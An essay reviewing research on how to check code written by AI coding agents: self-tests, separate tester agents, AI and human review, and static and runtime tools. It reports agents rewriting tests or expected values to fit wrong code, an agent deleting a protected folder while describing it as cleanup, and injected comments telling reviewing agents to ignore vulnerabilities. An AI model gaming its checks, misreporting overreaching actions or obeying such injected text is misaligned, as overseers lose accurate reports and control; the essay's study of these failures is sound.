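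Permission prompts can prevent damage because they let the user stop an action before the agent takes it. Little research has measured how well they do this on ordinary tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control addressed harmless requests that lead to out-of-scope actions. Researchers could help fill this gap by running Qu and colleagues' scenarios with prompts switched on and counting both the out-of-scope actions that users stopped and the prompts they had to answer.

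Prompts also depend on the user recognising an overstep from a short description. In one scenario, OpenHands deleted a folder called "legacy" that contained a file marked "do not delete" and a database script the company had to keep. The agent described this as cleaning up temporary leftovers, and a user who saw only that description might well have approved it.

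## Who should check the code: the agent itself, another model or a person?

A checker that shares the author's mistaken assumption will miss the resulting error. Suppose the agent that wrote the invoice export set March to end at midnight at the start of the 31st. When the developer asks for a more thorough test, the agent creates 31 invoices, one for the afternoon of each day in March. It uses the same wrong end date to work out which invoices the file should contain, so it expects 30 and finds 30. The test passes even though it includes an invoice from the 31st and runs the faulty comparison, because the expected result contains the same error as the code.

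A second check also adds less when both checkers make the same errors. Suppose 100 patches are faulty, and checkers A and B each miss 30 of them. If their misses are unrelated, B will miss about 30% of the 30 that got past A, so about 9 faulty patches get past both. If A and B misread requests in the same way, B might miss 23 of those 30 but only 7 of the other 70. B's recall is 70% in both cases, so measuring each checker alone would not reveal that 23 faulty patches get past the pair instead of 9.

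How much a checker has in common with the author depends on who it is and what it sees.

| Who checks | What the checker works from | Mistakes it is likely to share with the author |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the code | The request, the code and its own earlier reasoning | Any misreading of the request |
| A separate agent that writes tests from the specification | The request alone | Gaps in the request, and habits of the model if both agents use the same one |
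| Another model that reviews the patch | The request and the code | The same, plus assumptions that look natural once they are in the code |
| A person who reviews the patch | The request, the code and what they know about the company | Gaps that nobody thought about, and anything they accept without checking |

### The agent tests its own work

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines how agents come to submit wrong code after checking it themselves. The tasks came from finite element analysis, in which engineers divide an object into small pieces to calculate how it bends, stretches or vibrates. A faulty finite element program can run without errors and produce plausible numbers.

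Six models attempted 17 tasks five times in each of two agent programs, for 1,020 runs. The agents could run, test and revise their code. They submitted code in 926 runs, and 249 of those submissions (27%) failed a comparison with the researchers' reference programs. The researchers then looked for weaknesses in how the agents had checked the 249 faulty programs, and found more than one weakness in many runs.

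| Weakness in the agent's checks | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases or results | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| The tests checked only general properties | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 relied on checks such as whether a matrix was symmetric, which it can be even if its values are wrong |
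| The expected results shared an untested assumption or an error with the code | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the misreading in both the code and the expected results |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after its last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula that had passed and submitted it without another test |
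| The tests tolerated too large an error | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

The 71 runs with a shared error are about 8% of all submissions. The counts are approximate because language models assigned the labels. Three models labelled each run separately and agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth model decided the rest.

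Kimi K3's two failures needed different fixes. When it misread a material property, it needed an expected value from someone who had read the task correctly. In the other case, it had the correct value but discarded it, so a rule against editing the test would have been enough. Neither fix would have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, whose code needed testing on a less regular shape. A separate tester could have added that test, but only by thinking of a case the model had missed.

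Agents face a similar problem when the request includes little detail about formats or security. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave three coding agents 307 written requests, each with an empty folder, and ran hidden functional and security tests on the results. They then examined 30 failures by agents and 30 by models that had written the code in a single answer.

The agents had tested and revised their programs, but the revisions mostly fixed problems with the working environment, such as a missing package or a server that wouldn't start. Once their own scripts passed, the agents submitted code that still had the original defects.

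In 14 of 15 functional failures, the program's output or interface took the wrong form, such as a command-line tool when the tests required a web service. An agent that guesses the wrong form will usually make the same guess in its own test. In nine of ten failures to control dangerous input, the program had a defence, such as a list of forbidden values, that did not cover the attack. If the agent tests only the attack it wrote the defence to stop, the test will pass.

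The audit is small, and its requests left out details on purpose, so some of the wrong formats stem as much from the request as from the agent. Patir and colleagues also don't extend their conclusion to projects with existing tests, where an agent gets feedback from tests it didn't write.

### Why agents' tests still catch most inserted bugs

There is good evidence that agents write useful tests. In their study of over-editing, Goel and colleagues applied mutation testing to agents' patches for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They inserted 1,962 small bugs into the patched code and ran three sets of tests on each faulty version.

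| Tests | Share of inserted bugs caught |
|---|---|
| The project's existing regression tests in the same files | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent had added | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's tests | 77.1% |

The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, or 5.2% of the total. The agents' tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in code that the task required and 31.2% of those in unneeded code.

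These results are compatible with the failures in finite element analysis, because an inserted bug is not a shared error. It makes the code differ from what the agent intended, so a test based on that intention can detect it. If someone changed the invoice export to start the month on the 2nd, the agent's thirty-invoice test would fail, because the file would lack the invoice from 1 March. The original code is also wrong, but it passes because the code and the test follow the same mistaken intention.

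Goel and colleagues also studied only patches that had already passed the benchmark's tests, so the agents had mostly understood those tasks correctly. The 68.1% is therefore evidence that agents' tests are good at catching slips and protecting working code from later changes, but it doesn't measure how often they catch a misunderstanding. Agents wrote most of these tests after the fix, and few runs show a test that failed first and then passed.

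### A separate agent writes the tests

Hamdi and colleagues divided the work between two agents. One wrote the program. The other wrote tests for it, using the task description and a compiled copy of the program that it could run but whose source code it could not read. The tester kept its tests from one version to the next, described any problems to the coder in writing, and alone decided when to submit. The coder saw the names of the failing tests but never received the test files, so it could not change the tests to fit its code.

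In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that calculates how a rubber-like material deforms. Fable checked it on a simple case, and the result matched the known solution to within about 0.00000000001. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, tried other loads and shapes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra then added a test based on a physical rule: if every point on the edge of an object moves by the same amount, the points inside must move by that amount too. The program broke this rule, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the researchers' own evaluation.

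To measure reliability, the researchers estimated the chance that three attempts at the same task would all succeed. With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, the chance was 88.8%, and with the roles reversed it was 84.7%. When each model wrote the program alone in a single answer, the chance was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit of a separate tester, because the pairs could run and revise their code and the models giving single answers could not. The researchers did not try Astra or Fable as a lone agent that tests its own work, but they did try Claude Opus 5 this way, and its score rose from 65.9% to 77.1%. Running and revising the code could therefore account for much of the pairs' improvement.

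It is also unclear how a team should choose the tester. The researchers asked 15 models to write tests without running anything, and counted a test only if it accepted the reference program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. Astra did best, with 82.6% of its tests meeting that standard. Fable, the best of the 15 at writing the programs, managed 49.9%. Yet the pair with Fable as tester scored higher than the pair with Astra in that role. They had 6 and 10 failed submissions respectively, out of 85 each, so the difference could be chance.

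Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, separate the two roles more strictly. Their system, SecGent, works in five steps:

1. It searches a public catalogue of software weaknesses for the five entries most relevant to the task.
2. A testing agent reads the task and those entries, and writes one functional and one security test before any code exists.
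3. The system freezes the tests, so neither agent can change them later.
4. A coding agent reads the task and the same entries, and writes the program without seeing the tests.
5. If a test fails, the coding agent receives the error messages and may attempt up to two repairs. The system keeps a repair only if it makes a failing test pass without breaking the other one.

The freeze prevents a model from changing a correct expected value, as Kimi K3 did. The researchers evaluated SecGent on 119 small tasks in five programming languages, using hidden functional and security tests. The table shows how often a program passed both kinds of test.

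| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Average of four smaller open models |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the program and nothing checks it | 81.2% | 51.7% |
| The model also receives five catalogue entries, found by a simpler search | 86.6% | 61.9% |
| A coder revises its program until a reviewer approves it, for up to three rounds | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| SecGent | 92.1% | 71.6% |

SecGent did best, partly because of its separate tests and partly because it searches the catalogue better than the arrangement in the second row. Al Mamun and Uddin report that repairs based on test failures raised the joint rate by at most 6.7% of its previous value, so better information about likely weaknesses probably contributed more than the tests.

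A separate tester cannot supply information that neither agent has. SecGent's search included the relevant weakness among its five entries for 89.1% of the tasks. For the rest, the coder and the tester worked from the same incomplete list. The two agents also run on the same model, so they may tend to make the same mistakes. With the invoice export, a tester that had never seen the code would have a good chance of checking that an invoice from 31 March appears in the file. But the request doesn't specify which time zone determines when March ends, and both agents could choose the same wrong one.

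### Another model reviews the patch

A reviewer can detect problems that tests miss, such as a fix in the wrong place, but reading the author's solution may lead the reviewer to accept the author's assumptions. *Adversarial Review* compared several forms of review on 105 programming-contest problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The model solved 77% of the problems without any review, 77% when it criticised and revised its own code, 77% when a separate copy reviewed the code, and 75% when two copies reviewed it independently.

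Only more elaborate arrangements helped. In the most successful one, a critic examines the reviewer's comments, and the two debate them until they agree. The coding agent is not allowed to edit anything until then. This arrangement raised the success rate to 87%.

Simple review was more useful in Al Mamun and Uddin's experiment, where a reviewer raised the four smaller models' joint rate from 51.7% to 59.1%. That reviewer could send the code back up to three times, while the reviewers in *Adversarial Review* each had one chance. The tasks and models also differed, so it's unclear what caused the difference in results.

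The reviewer and critic raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 71.6% to 75.2%, or 18 more tasks out of 500, but the models processed about 4.5 times as much text. Two of the tasks show how such a review can help or do harm.

One case involved Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Clearing a chart also erased settings that hid some of its labels. Without a review, the agent wrote 45 lines that tried to restore the settings afterwards, and the patch failed the hidden tests. When the review was added, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic noticed it. The agent then wrote about 20 lines to change the operation that erased the settings, and this patch passed.

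The other concerned Astropy, a library for astronomers. The issue asked for a new option when writing tables to a text file. Without a review, the agent added the option in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In a separate run with the review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user read such a file back in. The issue did not mention reading files, but the critic did not object that the question was out of scope. The agent treated this reasonable question as a requirement. It added code for reading files and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line patch failed.

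These experiments measure whether a review improves the final code, but not the reviewer's recall or precision on real defects. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring these. It has an AI reviewer comment on 100 real pull requests, and a language model checks which comments match those that human reviewers made at the time.

In *Adversarial Review*, a single AI reviewer scored an F1 of 0.495 on this benchmark, two independent reviewers 0.503, and the reviewer and critic together 0.457. An F1 of about 0.5 could mean that precision and recall are both 50%, or that precision is 36% and recall is 82%. A team that receives hundreds of comments a day would find the reviewer with 36% precision much more tiring.

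More importantly, the human comments are an imperfect record of real defects, because people overlook bugs and also comment on style. An AI reviewer's precision score therefore falls when it finds a bug the person missed. The scores measure how closely AI reviewers resemble human ones. To measure recall on real defects, researchers would need patches whose defects they had identified independently, for example with stronger tests.

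The researchers found that the reviewer and critic sometimes agreed for bad reasons. In one case, the reviewer approved a patch and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer rejected the objection without citing any code, and the critic dropped it, so the final review didn't mention the bug. Someone who saw only the outcome would have thought that two reviewers had independently approved the patch. The researchers then required the critic to cite code or state that it could not, and required the reviewer to cite code in its reply. This raised F1 to 0.533, the best score in the comparison. They tested the new rule on the same 100 pull requests that had revealed the problem, so it may help less on other pull requests.

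### A person reviews the patch

The best-known study of how people judge agents' code is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review agents' patches as they would any other contribution. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

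Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model. Because maintainers disagree with one another and sometimes reject good work, the researchers also had them review human-written patches and used the results to adjust the estimate, which remained at about half.

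A summary of the study, daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, lists three kinds of reason for the rejections: poor code quality, damage to unrelated code, and failure to do the main thing the issue asked for. The last two are faults in the code's behaviour that the benchmark's tests had missed.

A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read, or approve code with a hidden flaw, so the study does not show that half of the patches were faulty or that human reviewers find half of all faults. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. A few rounds of comments might have made many of the rejected patches acceptable, but would have taken up the maintainers' time.

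Outside experiments, reviewers appear less strict than they say they are. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept a patch without asking for an explanation if it had passed its automated checks. They were less willing when AI had written the patch, whatever their level of experience. The gap was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour. For refactoring patches, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher.

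*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the agents' refactoring pull requests it examined. Some of the merged pull requests introduced new security scanner warnings without any visible discussion of security. Scanner warnings are not always real vulnerabilities, and reviewers may have considered them without writing anything down. Even so, a merged pull request is weak evidence that someone examined its security.

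Time pressure may explain part of the difference. He and colleagues studied a company that began a drive to double its output with AI. Each reviewer there ended up handling about twice as many patches as before. Within months of the drive's start, automated review covered more patches than human review did. A growing share of the human reviews were approvals without a comment.

The share of patches that developers later reversed or fixed stayed flat, so the company saw no sign that quality per patch had fallen. But a flat rate on a growing number of patches still means more faulty patches. The rate also includes only faults that somebody noticed, so it may leave out many security holes.

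### Should human review end?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that companies should stop requiring a person to review every patch. His argument has three parts:

- **Agents can do the job.** Code review is supposed to find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes. Monperrus claims that agents can serve all four purposes faster and more cheaply.
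- **Human review of AI-written code gives false assurance.** A person who reads hundreds of lines of plausible code is unlikely to find a subtle error, and will tend to approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass. The queue also grows as agents write more.
- **The costs now exceed the benefits.** Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and each defect that an agent finds first leaves less for a person to find.

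He proposes that an independent agent review each patch and that people step in only when the agent reports uncertainty or the change is high-risk. People would still approve major design decisions and code that legally requires a responsible person.

Data from He and colleagues support the second part. When review capacity ran short, people approved more patches without comment, and the rate of reversals did not rise as automated review spread. But the data come from one company, whose developers gained experience with the tools and received better models during the study. They cannot show what would have happened without the remaining human reviews.

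The first part has much weaker support. Monperrus presents no new data. He cites agents' success rates on SWE-bench, but METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches counted as successes. He also cites studies in which automated reviewers wrote comments of similar quality to people's, but this doesn't show that they find the same defects. He describes agents' reviews as consistent, whereas *Adversarial Review* suggests that a single AI reviewer may approve everything one time and list trivial complaints another.

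The most serious of the objections Monperrus answers is that a model reviewing code may miss the mistakes it tends to make when writing it. He recommends several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models, all of which must approve the patch, and specialised models for security. This would help to the extent that the reviewers' errors are unrelated. They would also have to vote separately, because a critic that argues with a reviewer may give in. Requiring everyone's approval increases false alarms. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound patches, and their errors are unrelated, they will block 27% of sound patches (1 − 0.9³), and someone will have to settle those objections.

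Monperrus's plan to involve people when an agent is uncertain has a similar weakness, because an agent that shares the mistaken assumption of the code's author has no reason to be uncertain. He recommends training reviewers to report their confidence accurately, which should help with cases a model finds difficult, but less with cases it finds easy and gets wrong.

Another objection is that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a patch, such as a comment telling it to ignore a vulnerability. Monperrus accepts that no complete defence exists and that human reviewers don't have this weakness. This is a strong reason for a project that takes patches from strangers to keep a person involved in review.

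Critics also say that only people can judge whether a change suits a system's long-term design or treats its users fairly. Monperrus replies that reviewers of individual patches rarely discuss such questions, and that these questions belong in design documents, requirements and monitoring after release. His reply is persuasive where a company does that work, but elsewhere patch review may be the only time anyone other than the author considers them.

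The disagreement with Monperrus is narrower than his title suggests, because he would keep human oversight for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received. Those changes are hard to identify in advance. The invoice export looks like a routine feature, but the request doesn't say which time zone applies or who may download whose invoices. Before the agent starts, a person who knows the company could settle both points in a few minutes, then confirm that a separate tester's expected results match those answers. For a change like this, that is probably a better use of the person's time than reading every line of the finished patch.

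## Which checks catch which failures, and which failures are hardest to detect?

Most experiments on AI-written code use only one kind of check, so they can't show whether a second kind would catch failures the first one missed. To learn that, researchers have to run several checks on the same programs and compare what each one flags.

### Four checks on the same C++ programs

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, did this with 8,918 programs written for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) wrote 7,223 of them, and human contestants wrote the other 1,695. The researchers applied four kinds of check:

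- **Functional tests:** the contests' public test cases.
- **Static analysis:** two tools, cppcheck and clang-tidy.
- **Sanitizers:** instrumentation that reports memory and arithmetic errors while the tests run.
- **Bounded model checking:** a tool called ESBMC, which searched for any input that could cause such an error. It followed each loop for up to ten steps and spent up to 60 seconds on each program.

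Sanitizers can report an error only if the program runs, so the researchers compared the tools on the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test. The sanitizers flagged 657 of these programs and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs appear on both lists. The overlap is the number flagged by both tools divided by the number flagged by at least one:

120 / (657 + 1,280 − 120) = 120 / 1,817 ≈ 0.07

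An overlap of 1 would mean that the tools flagged the same programs. If the tools had flagged programs independently, they would both have flagged about 170 of the same programs by chance (657 × 1,280 / 4,962), an overlap of about 0.10. They therefore agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

One reason is that ESBMC often reached no verdict. Of the 537 programs that the sanitizers flagged and ESBMC did not, it ran out of time on 290, could not read 145, and stopped with an error on three. It declared only the remaining 99 free of violations within its limits.

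Excluding the programs that ESBMC could not decide raises the overlap only to 0.087. Among the programs it could decide, ESBMC flagged 59% overall and 55% of those the sanitizers had flagged, so a sanitizer flag did not help predict ESBMC's verdict.

These figures count programs, not bugs, so two tools that flag the same program for different reasons count as agreeing. Counting flagged lines instead can treat related findings as unrelated. In an example from *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), one scanner flags line 66, where a program converts data into a risky storage format, and another flags line 97, where the program converts the same data back.

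### Two bugs that only one tool reported

For a task called "Bear and Raspberry", Gemma, one of the three models, wrote a program that reads a whole number n and later calculates n − 1. If n is −2,147,483,648, the smallest value its type can hold, the result is out of range, and C++ doesn't define what happens next. ESBMC found this input. The static tools gave no warning, and the sanitizers reported nothing because no test used that value.

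The contest's rules exclude that number too. In a real run, the program would probably stop before the subtraction, when it tried to create a list with a negative length. ESBMC was right about the arithmetic, but no contestant would have seen this failure.

Another of Gemma's programs repeatedly subtracts a number's smallest divisor above 1 and counts the steps until the number reaches zero. Starting from 10 billion, it subtracts 2 each time and needs five billion steps, but its counter can hold only about 2.1 billion. A sanitizer reported the overflow on three of the eight tests. ESBMC found no violation because it checked only ten iterations of each loop, and the researchers had switched off its warning about loops that run longer.

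In this study, a sanitizer's report is stronger evidence than ESBMC's because it describes an error that occurred on a real test. ESBMC flagged 1,160 programs that the sanitizers did not, but some of those flags depend on inputs that the contests rule out. The researchers had no independent list of the real bugs, so they could not calculate either tool's recall.

### How the choice of tool changes the comparison with human code

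The study also compared AI-written programs with human-written ones. The last column of the table gives the odds that a tool flags an AI-written program, divided by the same odds for a human-written one. The odds are the number of flagged programs divided by the number not flagged. The researchers adjusted all these figures for programs that share a task, the sanitizer figure also for the share of tests passed, and the cppcheck figure also for program length.

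| Tool | AI-written programs flagged | Human-written programs flagged | Adjusted odds for AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 times as high |
| cppcheck | 38% | 45% | 0.68 times as high |
| clang-tidy | 30% | 59% | Not reported |
| ESBMC, where it reached a verdict | 57% | 60% | 0.75 times as high |

A team would conclude that the models' code was more dangerous than people's if it used only sanitizers, but less dangerous if it used any of the other tools. The sanitizer result is the most convincing because it is based on errors that occurred, whereas most of cppcheck's warnings concerned code quality.

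Even the sanitizer result reverses among programs that passed every test, with sanitizers flagging 1.8% of the AI-written programs and 3.6% of the human-written ones. But only 19% of the AI-written programs passed every test, compared with 75% of the human-written ones, so this comparison includes only a small and unusually good group of AI-written programs.

The ESBMC comparison is weak because the tool reached a verdict on only 39.9% of all the programs, and the share was much higher for human-written programs (59%) than for Gemma's (33%). At first, ESBMC could read only about a tenth of the human-written programs because most contestants had loaded the whole C++ library with a single non-standard line that it could not process. Gemma never used that line. Mahmud and colleagues replaced it and made two other harmless edits, which nearly doubled the share of programs with a verdict.

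The three models are also older and much smaller than current frontier models, and contest programs are short. The study is good evidence that different tools flag different programs, but not that today's agents write more dangerous C++ than people do.

The comparison between AI-written and human-written code also varies by programming language. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, ran static analysis tools on more than 500,000 samples. General defect checkers flagged fewer AI-written samples than human-written ones in Python but more in Java. A security scanner flagged more AI-written samples in both languages.

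### What a second check adds

Suppose one check catches 60% of failures and another catches 50%. Out of 100 faulty patches, the first misses 40 and the second misses 50. How many get past both depends on whether they miss the same ones:

- **Unrelated misses:** the second check misses half of the 40 that got past the first, so 20 get past both.
- **Best case:** the second check catches all 40, so none get past both.
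- **Worst case:** the second check misses all 40, so it adds nothing.

If one check misses a fraction a of the failures and a second check misses a fraction b, the fraction that both miss is ab when their misses are independent. Otherwise, it can be anything from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reports how well two security scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, detected vulnerabilities in 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. Human reviewers checked each program for one particular weakness and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep caught 54%. Since 30% were caught by both, the two scanners together caught 58% (34 + 54 − 30). They would have caught about 70% if their misses were unrelated, so they tended to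 miss the same programs. A team already using Semgrep would gain only four percentage points by adding CodeQL.

Counting a program as vulnerable only when both CodeQL and Semgrep flag it raised precision to 76%, from 67% for CodeQL alone and 52% for Semgrep alone, but cut recall to 30%.

The same data show that a tool can get the overall share of secure programs nearly right while misclassifying many of them. Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, and the true share was 61%, but it was wrong about 35% of the programs. The totals nearly matched because it had about as many false alarms as misses.

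A second scanner may not flag any additional programs. In *SecDrift* (2026), the Python scanner Bandit flagged 515 AI-written programs. Semgrep flagged 363, all of which Bandit also flagged.

A second check can still catch new faults when it overlaps heavily with the first. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small services and ran the experiment five times, for 230 chances to catch a fault. A testing agent wrote one set of tests from the specification alone, then added a second set after reading the code. Both sets caught the fault in 186 cases, only the first set did in 27, and only the second did in seven. The overlap is 186/220, or about 0.85, but any two checks that each catch most faults must overlap heavily.

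The specification-based tests missed 17 cases and the later tests missed 37. Both sets missed ten of the same cases, compared with about three if their misses had been unrelated. Five of those ten were a single fault that both sets missed in every run.

Extra checks also bring extra false alarms. Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, combined four automated checkers for correctness, security, performance and style. Together they flagged 76% of the buggy samples but also half of the correct ones. In a test of every combination, the correctness checker alone was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 72.4% for all four together. This evidence is weak because the full experiment had only 99 samples and the test of combinations had 29.

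False alarms were a problem in Sion and April's study too. The agent that wrote the services produced a correct program in all 15 runs, but a rule that blocked any program failing one of the testing agent's tests would have blocked 14 of them. The main cause was the researchers' test runner, which could not run one common type of test. After they fixed it, the rule would still have blocked eight correct programs.

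### Static tools and design review

Two checks are most likely to complement each other when they judge code by different standards. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) compared static tools with design review on five files from AI agent projects. Four contained code, mostly for controlling what an agent may do, and the fifth written instructions for an agent. A person recorded eight problems in the files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed all five for design and security problems and reported 49.

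Semgrep found nothing in the four code files. Ruff, a Python checker, ran with every rule switched on. It reported many style issues but only partly matched one of the eight recorded problems. In that problem, a function that decides whether to permit a dangerous command returned "deny" after any error, so the rest of the program couldn't distinguish a refusal from an error. Ruff flagged the broad error handling but not this consequence.

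Another file calculated a score as 2 to the power of −age/half-life, which is always between 0 and 1 for the values the program uses. The code then checked whether the score was below 0. No static tool reported this pointless check, because none calculated the range of the formula.

The design review fully identified only two of the eight recorded problems. Across three later repeats, a structured review found 6 of 24, and a one-sentence request for defects found 5. Every review missed the same three faults in the written instructions: they broke off in the middle of a section, had inconsistent formatting, and contained placeholders that made their commands unusable.

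The comparison is small, and the person who recorded the eight problems was not independent of the author. Graders later rechecked about 75 findings from two of the AI reviews and judged eight false. The results support the claim that default static rules and design review check for different things, but they don't show how often either one works.

Static tools find more defects when they are given a project's rules. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes an experiment with 31 defects planted in pull requests. Free static tools with default settings found eight. The other 23 mostly broke a project's own conventions, and only a checker configured with those conventions found them. The researchers had given that checker the same types of rule they planned to break, so the result shows the value of writing rules down but doesn't show that the checker is better than the free tools.

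Other studies have found similar differences between kinds of check. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Semgrep found none of four known vulnerabilities in existing WordPress plugins, while reviews by language models found three, though not in every attempt. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) checked AI-written changes to open-source projects with tests, static analysis and manual inspection. Some changes passed every test but lacked the requested fix or feature, usually because no test covered it, and only manual inspection revealed the omission.

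### The five failures against the main checks

In the table below, "measured" means an experiment has shown the check catching or missing failures of that type. "Argued" means the entry follows from how the check works. "Unmeasured" means neither experiments nor arguments settle the question.

| Check | Correctness | Completeness | Security | Performance | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | Catch many (measured) | Miss features without a test (measured) | Miss many (measured) | Miss many (measured) | Miss most (argued) |
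| Requirement table | Catches some (argued) | Catches some (measured) | Catches breaches of stated rules (argued) | Catches breaches of stated limits (argued) | Misses them (argued) |
| Static analysis | Catches a few patterns (argued) | Catches stubs and unused values (measured) | Catches some (measured) | Unmeasured | Misses them (argued) |
| Sanitizers and fuzzing | Catch crashes and memory errors (measured) | Miss them (argued) | Catch memory flaws (measured) | Catch hangs (measured) | Miss them (argued) |
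| Formal proof | Catches breaches of the specification (measured) | Catches only what the specification lists (argued) | Catches only what the specification forbids (argued) | Can limit steps, not waiting time (argued) | Misses them (argued) |
| Security tests | Miss most (argued) | Miss most (argued) | Catch the attacks they try (measured) | Catch overload if they try it (argued) | Miss them (argued) |
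| Timed runs and query counts | Miss them (argued) | Miss them (argued) | Catch some overload risks (argued) | Catch slowness at the sizes they try (measured) | Miss them (argued) |
| Comparing the patch and logs with the request | Misses most (argued) | Catches false claims of completion (measured) | Catches some unsafe actions (argued) | Misses them (argued) | Catches many (measured) |
| Review by another model | Catches some (measured) | Catches some (measured) | Catches some (measured) | Unmeasured | Catches some (measured) |
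| Review by a person | Catches some (measured) | Catches some (measured) | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

All five unmeasured entries concern performance or human review. A team that relies on human reviewers to notice insecure or slow code has little evidence about how often reviewers notice it.

Each entry covers a whole type of failure, so it can hide large gaps in what a check catches. For example, static analysis catches some security flaws, but pattern rules can't find a missing ownership check. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes the same limit.

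The entries also come from different experiments with different code, so comparing them across a row or down a column is risky. A fair comparison would plant all five types of failure in the same programs and run every check on each program. Studies that use several checks often don't do this. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) applied static analysis and measured running time and memory only for patches that had passed the tests. That is a sensible way to save effort, but it can't show whether the other checks would have caught the patches that failed the tests.

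### Which failures are hardest to detect?

Without such an experiment, the best basis for a ranking is the four questions about detectability: whether the failure shows on ordinary inputs, whether an oracle exists, whether a machine can apply it, and whether the checker must know what the user intended. From hardest to easiest, they suggest this order:

1. **Scope.** All four answers are unfavourable, at least in part, because the only oracle is the request, which someone has to interpret.
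2. **Security.** The flaw never shows in honest use, and someone has to think of the attack before a machine can test for it.
3. **Performance.** The slowness appears only for large customers, and somebody has to set a limit. One timed run with enough data will then reveal it.
4. **Completeness.** The oracle is already in writing, but somebody has to turn each requirement into a test.
5. **Correctness.** The lost day shows on routine invoices, and a machine can apply the oracle.

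Scope failures are the hardest to detect and correctness failures the easiest under almost any weighting of the questions. The order of the other three is a matter of judgement. Counting unfavourable answers equally would put performance level with security or slightly above it. Security ranks higher here because users complain about a slow page, but a data leak may go unnoticed. Performance ranks above completeness because requests usually list the required functions but rarely set a time limit. A team that routinely tests with large customers could reasonably rank completeness above performance.

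The ranking describes typical cases, and individual failures vary widely. A wrong result that appears only when the clocks change is much harder to find than an unrequested change to a file whose name is obviously unrelated to the task. The ranking also doesn't account for harm. A flaw that exposes every customer's invoices deserves more effort than a slow export, even if both are equally easy to find.

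### In what order should a team run the checks?

If a team rejects a patch as soon as one check fails, the order affects the cost. Suppose check A costs c and rejects a share r of patches, and check B costs d and rejects a share s. Running A first costs c + (1 − r)d per patch on average, and running B first costs d + (1 − s)c. A should go first when

c/r < d/s,

that is, when it costs less per rejected patch. If a test run costs $0.10 and rejects 20% of patches, and a person's review costs $20 and rejects 40%, the figures are $0.50 and $50. Running the tests first costs $16.10 per patch on average, compared with $20.06 for starting with the person.

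The formula doesn't say which checks to include. That depends on what the others leave undetected, because a cheap check that only repeats an earlier one is a waste of money. For a patch like the invoice export, cost and coverage together suggest this sequence:

1. **A person settles the open questions before the agent starts.** They fix the time zone, the access rule, the time limit and the list of files the agent may change, because most of the later checks need the answers.
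2. **Scripts examine the patch without running it.** They compare the changed files with the permitted ones, run static analysis and search for exposed passwords. This takes seconds or minutes and would reveal the rewritten date function and perhaps the unused currency. It leaves faults that appear only when the program runs.
3. **The tests run.** They include a month-end invoice, a row for each requirement, a request from the wrong customer and a count of the queries for a large export. Programs in C or C++ also run with sanitizers. These tests would catch the other failures in the export, but not those that nobody thought to test for.
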